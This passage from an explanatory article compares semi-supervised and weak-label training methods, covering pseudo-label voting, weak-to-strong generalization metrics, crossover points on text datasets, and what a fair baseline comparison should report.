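The same study found a better use for the unlabelled images. It first fine-tunes CLIP and DINOv2 on the labelled images alone, each once with LoRA and once with AdaptFormer, which gives four models. Each model predicts a class for every unlabelled image, and the four predictions are combined into a soft pseudo-label. If three models predict "forest" and one predicts "river", the label is 75% forest and 25% river. The study then trains a fresh copy of CLIP or DINOv2 on these pseudo-labels.

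The method counts votes instead of averaging the models' probabilities, because some models are much more confident than others and would dominate the average. It also keeps every pseudo-label, so there is no confidence threshold to tune.

The method's average accuracy was between 60.5% and 61.5% in all six rows of the table. With LoRA and AdaptFormer, this was 5 to 10 points above the baseline. Most of the improvement came from combining models. Retraining a single model on its own image labels changed the average by between −3.2 and +1.2 points.

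This method has no safety guarantee. Unlike SAFEW, it doesn't compare its answer with a baseline, and it has no rule for falling back to one. It scored below the baseline in seven of the 48 comparisons that used LoRA or AdaptFormer. The largest loss was again on KITTI, where accuracy with DINOv2, LoRA and ten labels per class fell from 71.7% to 63.7%. The four models that voted had scored 64.3%, 59.1%, 71.7% and 49.8%, an average of 61.2%, so the vote brought the best model down towards the others. Plain averaging had the same weakness on the body fat data.

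Part of the improvement may not need unlabelled data, because the four models could vote directly on new images. That vote would be a fairer baseline than any one of the models, though it would be slower to run than a single model trained on the pseudo-labels.

### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Pseudo-labels can also come from a model that is weaker than the one being trained. In research on weak-to-strong generalization, a small model trains on true labels and then labels new examples for a larger model. Researchers usually measure success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

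(student − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when trained on true labels for the new examples. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 83.8% on one test, and the ceiling for a model with 14 billion was 93.4%. A student that scored 90% would have recovered about 65% of the gap between the two scores.

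That would be a success by this measure but could still fail the standard of safety. The supervised baseline here is the larger model trained on the same true labels as the small model. If there are as many of those labels as there are new examples, and both come from the same source, this baseline should score about as well as the ceiling. Any student well below the ceiling would then have scored higher if trained on the true labels instead of the weak ones.

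The comparison makes sense only where reliable labels exist. Researchers study this problem partly as a model of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, where there may be no reliable labels to train on.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) includes the missing baseline, which is the strong model trained on the same few true labels. Its "outperforming ratio" compares the student with that baseline. The paper also explains how the student can do better. Suppose the weak model recognises makes of car by their overall design and the strong model by their logos. The weak model's mistakes then act like random noise in the student's training, and random noise averages out over many examples. Mistakes that depend on features both models use don't average out this way.

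Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out the condition for squared loss. In their simplest case, the student is a linear model with unlimited weakly labelled examples. Let A be the error it would have with unlimited correct labels. Split the error of the weak labels into r, the part that the student can reproduce, and u, the part that it can't. Then

- the weak labels have an error of r + u
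- the student that trains on them has an error of A + r.

The student beats its teacher if u is greater than A, but it can't beat a student trained on unlimited correct labels. If A is 2 and the weak labels have an error of 5, the student's error is 3 when r is 1 and 6 when r is 4. Equally accurate weak labels can therefore help or harm, depending on the student.

A baseline trained on only a few correct labels has an error of A plus an estimation error, which shrinks as the number of labels grows. The weak labels are better while that estimation error is greater than r. For example, if r is 1 and 100 correct labels give an estimation error of 2.5, the weak labels are better. With 1,000 correct labels, the estimation error would be about 0.25 and the baseline would be better. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a related conclusion in a different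 framework, where training on weak labels doesn't converge to the right answer however many there are.

Combining weak labels with a few correct ones can do better than using either alone. Li and Cai prove that, for normally distributed features, the combination can beat every method that uses only the correct labels. This requires that the correct labels are few relative to the difficulty of the problem and that some mixture of the weak models captures most of the answer. Unlabelled data can't show whether a mixture is good enough. Li and Cai construct two cases that look identical without correct labels, but training on the same weak model's labels helps in one and hurts in the other.

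Training on a model's labels is less likely to succeed when that model learned from a different kind of data than it labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weak model trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs labelled artificially corrupted ones, and a strong model learned from those labels. The strong model rarely made as much use of its abilities as it did when all the photographs were ordinary. A larger teacher doesn't remove the problem, and *Enhancing Semi-Supervised Learning with Zero-Shot Pseudolabels* warns that naively using a large pretrained model's labels can make a smaller model worse if the large model doesn't suit the task.

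### Where extra data still help

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, defend weak labels against the criticism by Zhu and colleagues. They first repeated the earlier tests and largely agreed with the results. Even in those tests, with only five correct labels per class, training on weak labels before the correct ones raised scores on all six datasets, by 5 to 21 points. With about 50 correct labels per class, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +6.1 points.

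They object that those datasets are too easy, since most have few classes of similar size and need no specialist knowledge. They therefore assembled harder datasets and looked for the crossover point, the number of correct labels at which the baseline catches up. It was below 200 on four of the six older datasets, but above 1,000 on two of the new ones, a set of product reviews with 31 categories and a set of banking queries with 77.

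The table gives accuracy on the banking queries.

| Correct labels | Correct labels only | Weak labels, then correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| about 62 | 23.6% | 56.5% |
| 125 | 37.8% | 66.7% |
| 250 | 57.1% | 75.2% |
| 500 | 75.2% | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 84.9% | 86.5% |

These gains are large because the baseline has only 62 labels for 77 classes. At least 15 classes therefore have no labelled example, and the baseline cannot learn them. The 209 rules behind the weak labels supply some of the missing information.

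A high crossover point can come with a small gain. On the product reviews, weak labels added 2.5 points with about 360 correct labels but only 0.2 points with 5,805.

Another dataset consists of sentences from terms of service, which the model sorts into eight kinds of unfair term and a "fair" class that makes up over 90% of the data. Adding weak labels to 200 correct ones raised the F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, from 0.35 to 0.58. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 91.3% to 91.4%, so extra data can evidently help rare classes as well as harm them.

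Better rules also raised the crossover point. Zhang and colleagues revised the existing rules for a dataset of chemical research abstracts with help from a doctoral student who knew the subject. The rules' precision on the examples they covered rose from 55% to 63%, and the crossover point for F1 rose from about 800 labels to about 1,600. English rules were also useful for Chinese and Japanese, where applying them to machine translations of requests to a voice assistant gave crossover points above 1,000 labels.

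All these tests used RoBERTa or similar models, which are small and old by current standards. A newer language model would probably make a stronger baseline, but it could also write better rules, so the crossover point could move either way.

### What a fair comparison would report

The baseline should use the same pretrained model as the method under test and be tuned over as many settings. If the method combines several models, the baseline should too. For noisy labels, the comparison should also include ordinary training first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones, since Zhu and colleagues found this hard to beat.

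The report should also explain how the researchers chose their settings. In partial-label learning, each example comes with several possible labels, only one of which is right. Wang and colleagues say that researchers in this field systematically underestimated older and simpler methods because they had no agreed rules for choosing settings and their experiments were inconsistent.

An average gain can hide losses like the one on KITTI, so readers need every result to judge safety. Plotting the results against the number of labels would also show where the baseline catches up.

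Researchers should count every correct label they used, whether for training, tuning or writing rules. The people who wrote the rules for the banking queries had 250 labelled examples to study. With another 250 labels for training, the model scored 75.2%, the same as the baseline with 500, so the rules saved no labels. Training on the first 250 as well would probably bring accuracy close to the 82.2% in the table. The rules would then be worth having if writing all 209 took less work than labelling a few hundred more queries.
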